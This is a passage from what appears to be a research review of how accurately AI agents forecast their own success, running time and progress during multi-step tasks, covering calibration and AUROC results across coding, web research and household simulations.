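The typical error counts misses in both directions, while in the average overestimate, forecasts that are too short offset those that are too long. The slope comes from a regression of the logarithm of the forecast on the logarithm of the running time:

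log(forecast) = α + β log(running time)

If the slope β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. The forecast is 7.8 times as long with a slope of 0.89 and 13 times as long with a slope of 1.12. The proportional error therefore changed little with length. These agents could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, though individual forecasts were often far off.

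Earlier results from the same project look different. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post, reported that Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3 and Sol by a factor of 7. The errors were largest on short tasks, and forecasts were close to the actual times only on tasks that took hours.

On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast around an hour and a half for almost every task, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. This is like forecasting an 80% chance of success on every task. Opus 4.8 looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long.

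The mix of tasks may explain part of the change between August and October, because the average overestimate fell from 7 times to 3 even for Sol, which appears in both sets of results. Exam questions made up about a third of the August tasks and under a quarter of the October tasks. Agents can answer some exam questions in 20 seconds, but the prompt asked for a number of minutes, so even a forecast of one minute would be three times the actual time. Sorting tasks by their actual running time also exaggerates the error on short ones, because the short group then includes runs that happened to stop early, whose forecasts look too long.

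Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also varied how long agents worked on the same task, which holds the task's difficulty fixed. They told each agent to work for a set time, and the longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Astra worked about 12 times longer on the longest request than on the shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. All three agents scored the same at both lengths on nearly two thirds of tasks. If an agent became more confident just because it had worked longer, the extra confidence would usually be unjustified. They did not ask for success forecasts in these runs, so they could not check whether agents became more confident.

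### Time forecasts and success forecasts

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take and still be too optimistic about succeeding. For example, it might forecast 30 minutes of work and a 90% chance of success, then stop after 10 minutes with a wrong answer.

These studies measure running time until the agent stops, whether or not it has solved the problem. On ProgramBench, Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Some overestimates might therefore have been reasonable forecasts of the time needed to do the job properly, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation for them. When the August analysis included only runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5 still overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9.

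Errors about time are also much easier to fix, because an agent can check a clock but not the results of hidden tests. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 if it could see the timestamps from its session, and by a factor of 5.38 without the timestamps and other time cues.

Agents in the project also rated their own work on ProgramBench from 0 to 100. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed. Opus 5 rated its work 11 to 15 points too low, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated its work 7 points too high. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated theirs about 20 points too high.

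| Model | Average true score | Error in self-score | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | +20 | about 81 |
| Opus 4.8 | 65.1 | +20 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | +7 | about 89 |
| Opus 5 | 96.8 | −11 to −15 | 82 to 86 |

The true scores span 36 points but the implied self-scores span only about 8, so the shift from overrating to underrating comes mostly from better programs rather than different ratings. The comparison is loose because the two older models were asked for a rating along with the task, while the two newer ones were asked afterwards.

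These self-scores are not forecasts of success, so a model can underrate the quality of its work and still be overconfident about fully solving the task. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on a run that passed 99.5% of the tests, so it underrated the share it had passed. But ProgramBench counts a program as fully solved only if it passes every test. This one did not, and an 86% forecast of success would have been too high for a set of runs like it.

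The largest errors came on php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language. Sol and Opus 5 both lowered their ratings, but only to about 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. This is consistent with overconfidence on very large tasks, but it is a single program, and the researchers did not break the self-scores down by program size or running time.

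## Forecasts tracked by step number

To test whether an agent becomes more overconfident as it works, researchers ask it to restate its forecast after every step. For each step number, they average the forecasts across runs and compare that average with the share of runs that succeeded. Comparing short tasks with long ones does not show whether overconfidence grows during a task.

Results tracked by step number are easy to apply to a run in progress. Li and colleagues also collected a number at every step, but they aligned these numbers by fraction of the run completed.

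Researchers also have to decide whether the average for a given step, such as step 40, should include runs that have already ended. The two studies that provide most of the evidence made opposite choices.

### Ten models on real software issues

Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical problem. Each task asks an agent to fix a real software issue by changing the code in a repository. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two models. Agents rarely reached the limit of 70 tool calls.

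In a message after each call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the issue with the calls it had left. They asked again after it submitted its work. In the instructions, they told the agent that some tasks might be impossible for it and that they were judging the accuracy of its forecasts rather than its success.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

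The results for ranking were also mixed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after their first tool call. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated the successes from the failures. But their forecasts also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, which narrowed the gap.

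Several Sonnet models ranked their runs significantly better when the final message asked them to assess the work they had submitted. A user who can wait should therefore ask again at the end rather than rely on the last forecast the agent gave while working.

### What happens to finished runs

Barkan and colleagues counted every task at every step up to step 70, even if the run ended early. For example, if an agent submitted its work at the 15th tool call, they used its forecast from that call for all later steps (described in an appendix to the paper).

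Suppose an agent solves tasks A and B and submits both by step 15. It is still working on tasks C and D at step 40, and it will fail both.

| Task | Forecast at step 1 | Forecast at step 10 | Forecast at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (solved) | 80% | 92% | 92%, carried forward |
| B (solved) | 70% | 90% | 90%, carried forward |
| C (failed) | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| D (failed) | 64% | 74% | 91% |
| **Signed gap, all four runs** | +0.22 | +0.34 | +0.42 |
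| **AUROC, all four runs** | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At step 10, both successes have higher forecasts than both failures. By step 40, the forecasts for A and B can no longer change, while those for C and D have kept rising. AUROC ends lower than it started, as it did for the Sonnet models.

The Sonnet models were already overconfident, and their average forecasts moved further from the truth. Every run stays in the average, so the gap widened because the forecasts rose, not because the mix of runs changed. This is good evidence that an agent can become more overconfident as it works.

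But only runs C and D are still in progress at step 40. Their average forecast is 93% and neither succeeds, so the gap for these runs is +0.93 instead of +0.42. Carrying forecasts forward can make late forecasts look much less overconfident than they are for the runs still in progress.

### Short searches

Lin and colleagues scored each step only on the runs that reached it. Their shorter experiment used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. It could look up an article by title or give its final answer, and it had at most six steps. At each step, it stated how confident it was in that action and how likely its final answer was to be correct.

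| Step | Runs reaching it | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The gap averaged −0.096 over the first two steps (95% interval −0.149 to −0.041) and +0.286 over the last three (+0.144 to +0.415). The difference between these averages is +0.381 (+0.248 to +0.505), so the shift is clear even though few runs lasted long. The figure for step 6 alone is very rough because it is based on only 15 runs. Two of them succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%.

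The gap grew for different reasons before and after step 3. Between steps 1 and 3, the mean forecast jumped from 49% to 84% while the success rate hardly changed. Some of that rise was justified because the agent had started out underconfident, but the forecast ended up above the success rate. After step 3, the agent lowered its forecasts, but the success rate fell much further because most of the runs that were going well had ended.

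*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, suggests why forecasts might jump after a few lookups. A code interpreter returns an error message when a program crashes, but a search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. Agents then treat having searched as evidence that they are right. This fits the HotpotQA results, but the agent in that experiment had no other kind of tool for comparison.

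Pooling the forecasts obscures the shift from early underconfidence to late overconfidence. The 954 forecasts together have an ECE of 0.125 (0.102 to 0.165), but ECE doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. Their average is only about one percentage point above the matching success rate, because the early and late errors cancel out. A single correction fitted to all the forecasts would therefore leave most of the late overconfidence in place.

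Calculating ECE separately for each step did not reliably reveal the shift either. Lin and colleagues left out steps 5 and 6, which had fewer than 30 forecasts each. The worst of the remaining steps had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled figure, but the typical ratio was 2.2 in simulations of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups. The observed ratio is therefore weak evidence that calibration changes during a run. The signed gap takes fewer runs to estimate.

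### Household tasks with a 50-step limit

Most HotpotQA runs took exactly three steps, so Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. They tested two small open-weight models with a limit of 50 steps. Each model attempted most games three or four times. The intervals below come from resampling whole games, because attempts at the same game share its difficulty.

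| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (games) | 512 (134) | 416 (134) |
| Average steps per run | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Success rate | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 (−0.180 to −0.052) | +0.301 (+0.240 to +0.356) |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 (+0.362 to +0.480) | +0.832 (+0.790 to +0.867) |
| Change | +0.536 (+0.456 to +0.619) | +0.530 (+0.463 to +0.600) |

Qwen started out underconfident and Llama overconfident, but the gap rose by almost the same amount for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered the same HotpotQA questions in another test, also became more overconfident late in its runs.

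Llama's gap of +0.832 after step 40 is close to the largest possible. Its forecasts after that step averaged at least 83%, while at most 17% of those runs succeeded. The real success rate was probably close to zero, because the published averages imply that Llama's successful runs took about 13 steps and that nearly all its failed runs used the full 50.

Llama's forecasts rose, since they averaged at most 62% over the first ten steps. By the same calculation, Qwen's forecasts averaged at most 40% in the early steps and at least 42% in the late ones. Qwen may therefore have raised its forecasts very little, and most of the change in its gap may have come from a lower success rate among the runs still going.

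The Llama results also exclude three of the 16 batches of runs, because the researchers abandoned a whole batch whenever the simulator's planning program took more than two minutes to respond. This may have removed some types of situation more than others, though it is unlikely to explain a change of 0.53.

The planning program calculates how many steps remain from any position, and the researchers used it to find each run's first mistake, meaning a step that increased the number remaining. Qwen made at least one mistake in 201 runs and Llama in 258. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. Average confidence in that step was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama.

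In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. For runs without one, the success rates work out to roughly 78% and 71%. Some of the difference arises because failed runs are longer, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. But repairing a mistake also uses steps, and an agent that ignores this will be too optimistic about the rest of the run.

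### Doubtful steps, confident forecasts

The same agents were underconfident about individual steps. Over the first ten steps, Qwen's average step confidence was 0.225 below the share of steps it got right, and over the last ten it was 0.311 below. For Llama, the differences were 0.107 and 0.133. Late in a run, both agents overestimated their chances of finishing the task even though they underrated their individual steps.

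This finding depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal, and about 96% of steps met that standard. Looking in an empty cupboard could count as correct even though it achieved nothing. An agent that was 75% confident that each step was useful, when only half of its steps brought it closer to the goal, would be overconfident about usefulness but look underconfident by this standard. A stricter definition would shrink the reported gap and might reverse it.

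The lenient definition also explains how both errors can occur in the same run. If an agent takes 50 aimless steps without undoing any progress, every step counts as correct, but the agent still fails the task. So even when an agent's confidence in its steps is too low, its forecasts for the whole run may not be.

### Step number as a predictor

An agent's forecast is useful only if it adds to what the user already knows, and the user always knows the step number. Lin and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model that predicted success from the step number alone, and tested it on held-out runs. They also tested the running product of the agent's step confidences.

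| Agent | Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Agent's forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agent's forecast | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

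The step number predicted outcomes better than the agent's forecast on all three measures for both agents, and the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Successful runs tended to finish early and failed ones to continue towards the limit, so a run still going at step 40 would probably fail. The product of step confidences shrinks with every step, so it partly reflects the step number, which may be why it ranked runs better than the forecasts did.

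The comparison of ECE and Brier scores is somewhat unfair to the agents because the statistical model, unlike the agents, had learned from the outcomes of hundreds of similar runs. That advantage does not explain the difference in AUROC, because ranking earlier steps above later ones would give about the same result.

But AUROC has a different problem here, because it pools forecasts from all steps. Llama's failed runs contributed about 50 forecasts each and its successful ones about 13. If forecasts rise during every run, the highest ones will come mostly from late steps, which belong mostly to failed runs. AUROC could then fall below 0.5 even if successful and failed runs had identical forecasts at each step. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 therefore does not show that, among runs at the same step, those with higher forecasts are more likely to fail.

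The step number cannot help with that choice either, because it is the same for both runs. Hathidara tested how much this matters with two older Qwen2.5 models, each on 128 ALFWorld tasks. The table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where available.

| Steps included | Predictor | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Agent's forecast | 0.740 (0.704–0.776) | 0.698 (0.650–0.746) |
| All | Step number | 0.817 (0.777–0.857) | 0.755 (0.722–0.792) |
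| First three | Agent's forecast | 0.689 (0.640–0.733) | 0.722 (0.667–0.774) |
| First three | Step number | 0.499 | 0.500 |

Over whole runs, the step number again did better than the agents' forecasts. Over the first three steps, when stopping a bad run would save the most work, the step number was no better than guessing, but the forecasts were still informative.

Much of that information concerned which tasks were hard. Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task at the same step, which removes the effects of task difficulty and step number. AUROC was then 0.633 for the smaller model (0.565 to 0.715) and 0.616 for the larger one (0.572 to 0.667), so the forecasts contained a little information about how a particular attempt was going.

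The step number also predicts outcomes less well when runs have similar lengths. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.562, against 0.591 for the agent's forecast. The forecast had the worse Brier score, 0.251 against 0.228. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Barkan and colleagues kept step number from affecting AUROC by calculating it separately at each step number.

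### What a live monitor would face

When someone reads an agent's forecast at step 45 of an ALFWorld run, the relevant gap is the one Lin and colleagues measured among runs still going at that step. That gap was large for both models, so an optimistic forecast that late is not a good reason to let the run continue.

Each agent needs its own correction. Early in a run, Qwen's forecasts needed raising by about 0.12 and Llama's needed lowering by about 0.30. The correction also depends on the step limit. If the agents had been allowed 100 steps, some of the runs still going at step 45 might have succeeded, and the same forecasts would then have been less overconfident.

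The gap among runs still going cannot show that working longer makes an agent overconfident. In Hathidara's experiment, the smaller model's forecasts averaged about 48% both over its first three steps and over all steps. Its gap was still larger over all steps (+0.42) than over the first three (+0.28), because most of the later steps came from runs that failed.

Asking for a forecast after every step may also affect the forecasts. Barkan and colleagues made each request in the same conversation as the work, so the agents could see their earlier forecasts and may have stayed close to them. An agent first asked at step 40 might give a different number.

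Forecasts can also fall during a run. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight recent models on simulated household tasks and found that their predictions of the final outcome fell towards the actual results as runs went on. However, the study divided runs into thirds instead of using step numbers.

Grouping forecasts by step number instead of by fraction of the run completed can change whether an agent appears overconfident or underconfident. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 0.166 at step 1. When Lin and colleagues grouped the same forecasts by fraction of the run completed, the agent was overconfident in the first quarter. Only runs with at least four steps have a step in the first quarter, and just 55 of the 300 runs were that long. Those 55 runs succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 66% for all 300.

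## Forecasts tracked by fraction of the run completed

Researchers can compare runs at the same fraction of their length, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, rather than at the same step number. Every run reaches each of these points, so every average covers the same runs, and the gap between the average forecast and the success rate can change only if the forecasts change.

The two methods can give opposite trends for the same forecasts. Suppose two runs succeed after 8 steps and two fail after 80. In all four, the forecast is 80% for the first quarter of the run, 70% at halfway and 60% at three quarters.

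| Point of comparison | Runs counted | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 4 | 80% | 50% | +0.30 |
| 75% of the run | 4 | 60% | 50% | +0.10 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 80% | 50% | +0.30 |
| Step 60 | 2 | 60% | 0% | +0.60 |

The overconfidence gap shrinks when forecasts are tracked by fraction of the run completed, but doubles when they are tracked by step number, because only failed runs last until step 60. A study that finds forecasts falling during runs therefore does not necessarily contradict the growing gap among runs still in progress on ALFWorld.

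### Coding runs watched by a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes. A second agent built on the same model then read the record up to each checkpoint and estimated the chance that the run would succeed. Other agents made forecasts before and after the run.

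| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast at 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Forecast at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Forecast at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Between the first and last checkpoints during the run, the gap fell from +0.32 to +0.12 for GPT, from +0.65 to +0.45 for Gemini, and from +0.31 to −0.10 for Claude. Forecasts that start out too optimistic should drop like this. But if the models were learning from the run, their forecasts would drop mostly on runs that went on to fail.

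Forecasts fell on 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on successful runs (by 46 points) than on failed ones (by 38), the opposite of what they should do if Claude were learning from its progress. That difference is only just statistically significant. Claude's AUROC also dropped, from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, which might be a sign of learning but might also be noise, since only 22 runs succeeded.

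Claude's results also show that forecasts can be poor even when the gap is small. The gap went from +0.10 at halfway to −0.10 at three quarters, so it must have been close to zero somewhere in between. But ECE was 0.19 at halfway and 0.21 at three quarters, and AUROC was 0.52 at both points, so using the forecasts to decide which runs to stop would have been barely better than picking at random.

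It is unclear why the doubt grew. Three quarters of the way through, a run contains wrong turns and often no finished solution, which may look bad even when the agent is about to succeed. The prompt may also have indicated how little of the run was left, since the published excerpt refers to progress "at 25/50/75% of execution". An unfinished patch is more worrying when the run is nearly over. A monitor watching a live run would not have that information.

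### Why the finished patch restored confidence

After the run, forecasts went back up to between 61% and 77%. For Claude, the rise from the last checkpoint was 44 points. The agents that reviewed the finished work saw the task description, the patch and the changed code, but not the run that had produced them or its wrong turns. The rise came from this difference in evidence, not from any forecaster revising its estimate.

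Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws the reviewer's attention to whether the code looks plausible and away from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that made the forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success. It thought the biggest risk was getting the browser engine's exact name for the setting right without an outside reference. The reviewer saw code that handled the new setting and different software versions, judged the logic sound, and gave the patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed.

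Reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches a forecast of at least 70%. They were slightly worse at telling successful runs from failed ones than the agents that had seen only the task and the original code. Their AUROCs were 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that seeing the patch didn't help. Reviewers told to look for bugs gave lower forecasts, which fits the explanation.

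Another possibility is that models favour their own work. The researchers checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. Both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, rather than each favouring its own. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. These ratings are consistent with GPT's higher success rate on the full set of tasks.

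The rebound may also partly explain why the Sonnet models' forecasts rose in the study by Barkan and colleagues. The study's later averages included more and more forecasts carried forward from work the agent was ready to submit.

### Web research becomes predictable at the end

Li and colleagues asked the agents themselves for a numerical forecast at each step. They tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on two sets of hard web research questions (BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart) and on the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Each model attempted every question eight times. To compare runs by fraction completed, the researchers kept only runs with at least 11 steps and measured AUROC at every tenth of the run.

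Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs eventually succeeded. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and success from 46 to 34 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) equaled this gap at both points (0.46 and 0.34), so confidence was too high in practically every group of runs.

The main prompt, however, asked how likely the current step was to yield useful, relevant information, which is a kind of step confidence, so these differences are not quite signed gaps. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches would be useful and still answer only 31% of the questions correctly. The averages show that a user shouldn't read the numbers as chances of success, but not how far the agents overestimated those chances.

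The size of the fall is uncertain too. In another analysis, Li and colleagues compared each run's final confidence with its average over the first 70% of the run. Final confidence was 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. With a success rate of 31%, those changes would barely change the overall average, whereas the first analysis found a 12-point fall. The two analyses use different starting points and may weight the runs differently.

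The results for ranking are clearer. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 halfway through the run. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the end. Measures based on token probabilities did no better early on, and neither did statistical models that combined them with stated confidence.

If a user stopped every run whose confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, they would catch 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. They would lose nearly as many good runs as if they had stopped the same number at random. At the end of the run, the same threshold catches fewer failures (46%), but 95% of the runs it flags are failures.

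Waiting until the end of a run also worked better when the agents acted on their confidence. Li and colleagues tested one method that made an agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run, and another that let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three sets of questions with both models they tried.

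### Path switching

The researchers attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, in which agents keep abandoning one line of search for another. An agent's confidence in a search it is about to drop is a poor guide to its eventual answer.

In one run, the question was who had been headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and become an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels.

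| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Tried a similar search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel Prize and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates among his school's former students | 90% |
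| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence was lowest on the search that led it to Bartels. Stopping the run at that point because confidence was falling would have prevented a correct answer.

Path switching was common. The researchers detected it by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found, but it rarely flagged a switch where there was none. At least one switch appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese questions and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

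Confidence also became more informative after an agent's last switch. The researchers checked whether this was just because hard questions cause more switching and are also harder to predict. They grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often the model got them right and compared AUROC one step before the last switch with AUROC five steps after it.

| Questions | AUROC before the last switch | AUROC after it |
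|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 0.57 | 0.77 |

So difficulty doesn't explain the improvement. But the steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway. A better test would compare steps equally far from the end in runs that had just switched and runs that hadn't.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts on one of the models and found the same weak start and sharp late rise in AUROC. This is reassuring, because with both prompts the model estimated its chance of reaching the correct final answer instead of the usefulness of a step. However, the estimate covered only continuing along the current path. An agent could rightly give that path a 20% chance and still expect to succeed by switching to another, which a forecast for the whole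 run would have to take into account.

The early steps contained more information about the outcome than the agents' confidence captured. A newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 versus 0.81.

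### Tasks where actions have lasting effects

An agent can abandon a line of web research without lasting effects, but if it has changed files or installed the wrong software, those changes may affect the rest of the run. Li and colleagues therefore expected early confidence to be more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They tested three of the five models, and the table shows the average across those three.

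| AUROC of stated confidence | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research and exam questions | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Early confidence was indeed more informative on Terminal-Bench, but the advantage was gone by the end of the run. Agents also switched paths less often there, with a detectable switch in half of the runs and an average of 2.1 switches per run.

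This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Agents' confidence on Terminal-Bench was already fairly informative a fifth of the way through the run, when they had learned little about how their attempts were going, so they may just have recognised which tasks were easy. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

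Mid-run forecasts can be uninformative even when an agent's actions have lasting effects. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied also changed files, yet forecasts made halfway through their runs had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.64. Those forecasts came from a second agent, and the tasks were different. Either difference could explain the lower figures.

### Progress so far and the final outcome

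An agent may misjudge what it has already done as well as what it will achieve. EmbodiedMonitor, the test of eight models on simulated household tasks, measured both. Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 tasks, from waving or finding an object to chores with several parts. The simulator sometimes interfered without reporting an error, for example by making the agent drop something. Before each action, the agent listed the requirements it had met so far and those it expected to have met by the end.

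Agents usually began by predicting that they would meet nearly every requirement. They lowered these predictions as they worked, and the predictions became more accurate but were still too high when the task ended. Meanwhile, the agents increasingly overstated how much they had already done, by between 10.6 and 22 percentage points in the later stages, depending on the model.

These trends are compatible. For example, an agent might meet only two of a task's four requirements by the end of a run. At the start, it correctly reports that it has met none but predicts that it will meet all four. Near the end, it has met two but believes it has met three, and it now predicts a final total of three. Its error about progress has grown from zero to one requirement, while its error about the outcome has shrunk from two to one. When the run stops, progress and outcome are the same, so an agent that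 still overstates its progress must also overstate its outcome.

Yang and colleagues think progress gets harder to judge later in a run because the agent has to work out which requirements it has met and whether any it met earlier no longer hold. Early on, almost nothing is done, so "nothing yet" is usually the right answer.

The agents were particularly prone to count actions as progress when those actions had achieved nothing. One agent, which had to wash its face and eat some bread, picked up an eggplant and ate that instead. It inferred that it had eaten the bread and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. Another agent dropped its bread, noticed that its hand was empty, and concluded that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor.

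When agents kept the same prediction from one report to the next, their confidence in it rose after they reported progress, but rose by less if the progress was false. When agents falsely reported progress and changed their prediction, the share of requirements they expected to meet by the end rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, and the accuracy of their predictions fell by 27.3 points. This is direct evidence that missing a mistake can make an agent more optimistic about the whole task.

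Agents kept their previous prediction 87.5% of the time, and in 90.9% of those cases they predicted that they would meet every requirement. Most of the changes they did make were improvements.

In this study, confidence is the probability each agent gave that its list was exactly right. An agent could therefore be 90% confident that it would fail, and its confidence was a forecast of success only when it predicted complete success, as it usually did. Averaged over the eight models, the ECE of this confidence fell from 0.36 before the task to 0.28 during it and 0.22 afterwards, so the models became better calibrated, but they remained overconfident.

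Agents sometimes understate their progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested agents on τ²-bench, in which they help simulated customers with problems such as a slow phone connection. The agents had to end each message to the customer with a label for the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label in at least 87% of messages before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but in only 6% to 12% of messages in between. In the five systems that did worst in this middle stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task as complete.

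A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled every message in the middle stage correctly once the researchers ignored some extra formatting around its replies. After it finished the task, it gave the right label 48% of the time, and all its errors were too cautious.

The results may differ from those on the household tasks because the agents had to report different things. A household agent had to work out from images and object records whether each requirement was met. A support agent had to update a label, and it might have repeated the old label even when it could have correctly reported changing a setting. The labels also don't include probabilities, so they can't show whether the support agents would have been underconfident about the outcome.

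### What the final length gives away

Comparing runs by fraction completed is a good way to see whether forecasts drift over a fixed set of runs. It also avoids one of the problems Hathidara identified with pooled AUROC, because it never compares a forecast from near the end of one run with a forecast from the start of another.

Each stage covers the same runs only if all the runs are long enough, though. The simplest household tasks allowed just two or three rounds of action, and a two-round run can't have an early, a middle and a late stage. Short runs therefore dropped out of some of the averages in EmbodiedMonitor, and part of the trend could come from the change in tasks. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving out runs with fewer than 11 steps, which would also have excluded the seven-step Bartels run. Their results therefore don't cover quick successes or quick failures.

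In the HotpotQA experiment, Lin and colleagues found overconfidence in the first quarter of the run, underconfidence in the middle half, and overconfidence again in the last quarter. Only the longer runs had a step in the first quarter, so the early overconfidence could depend on which runs were included. Every run has a last step, so all 300 runs counted in the last quarter, and the late overconfidence can't be due to short runs dropping out.

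A run's final length is also related to its outcome. On HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues added final length to a simple statistical model that used the step number, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A live monitor could not have made this improvement, because it would not have known the final length.

The same problem can affect comparisons of forecasts made halfway through each run. An agent that lowers its forecast a little at every step will have lowered it more by the middle of a long run than by the middle of a short one. If long runs fail more often, the agent could rank runs better than chance without noticing anything about how the work was going.

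These averages also cannot show whether agents are more overconfident on long tasks than on short ones, because each average mixes runs of different lengths. The average gap could fall even if the gap on the longest tasks were large and growing. To find out, researchers would have to report the forecasts separately by task length.

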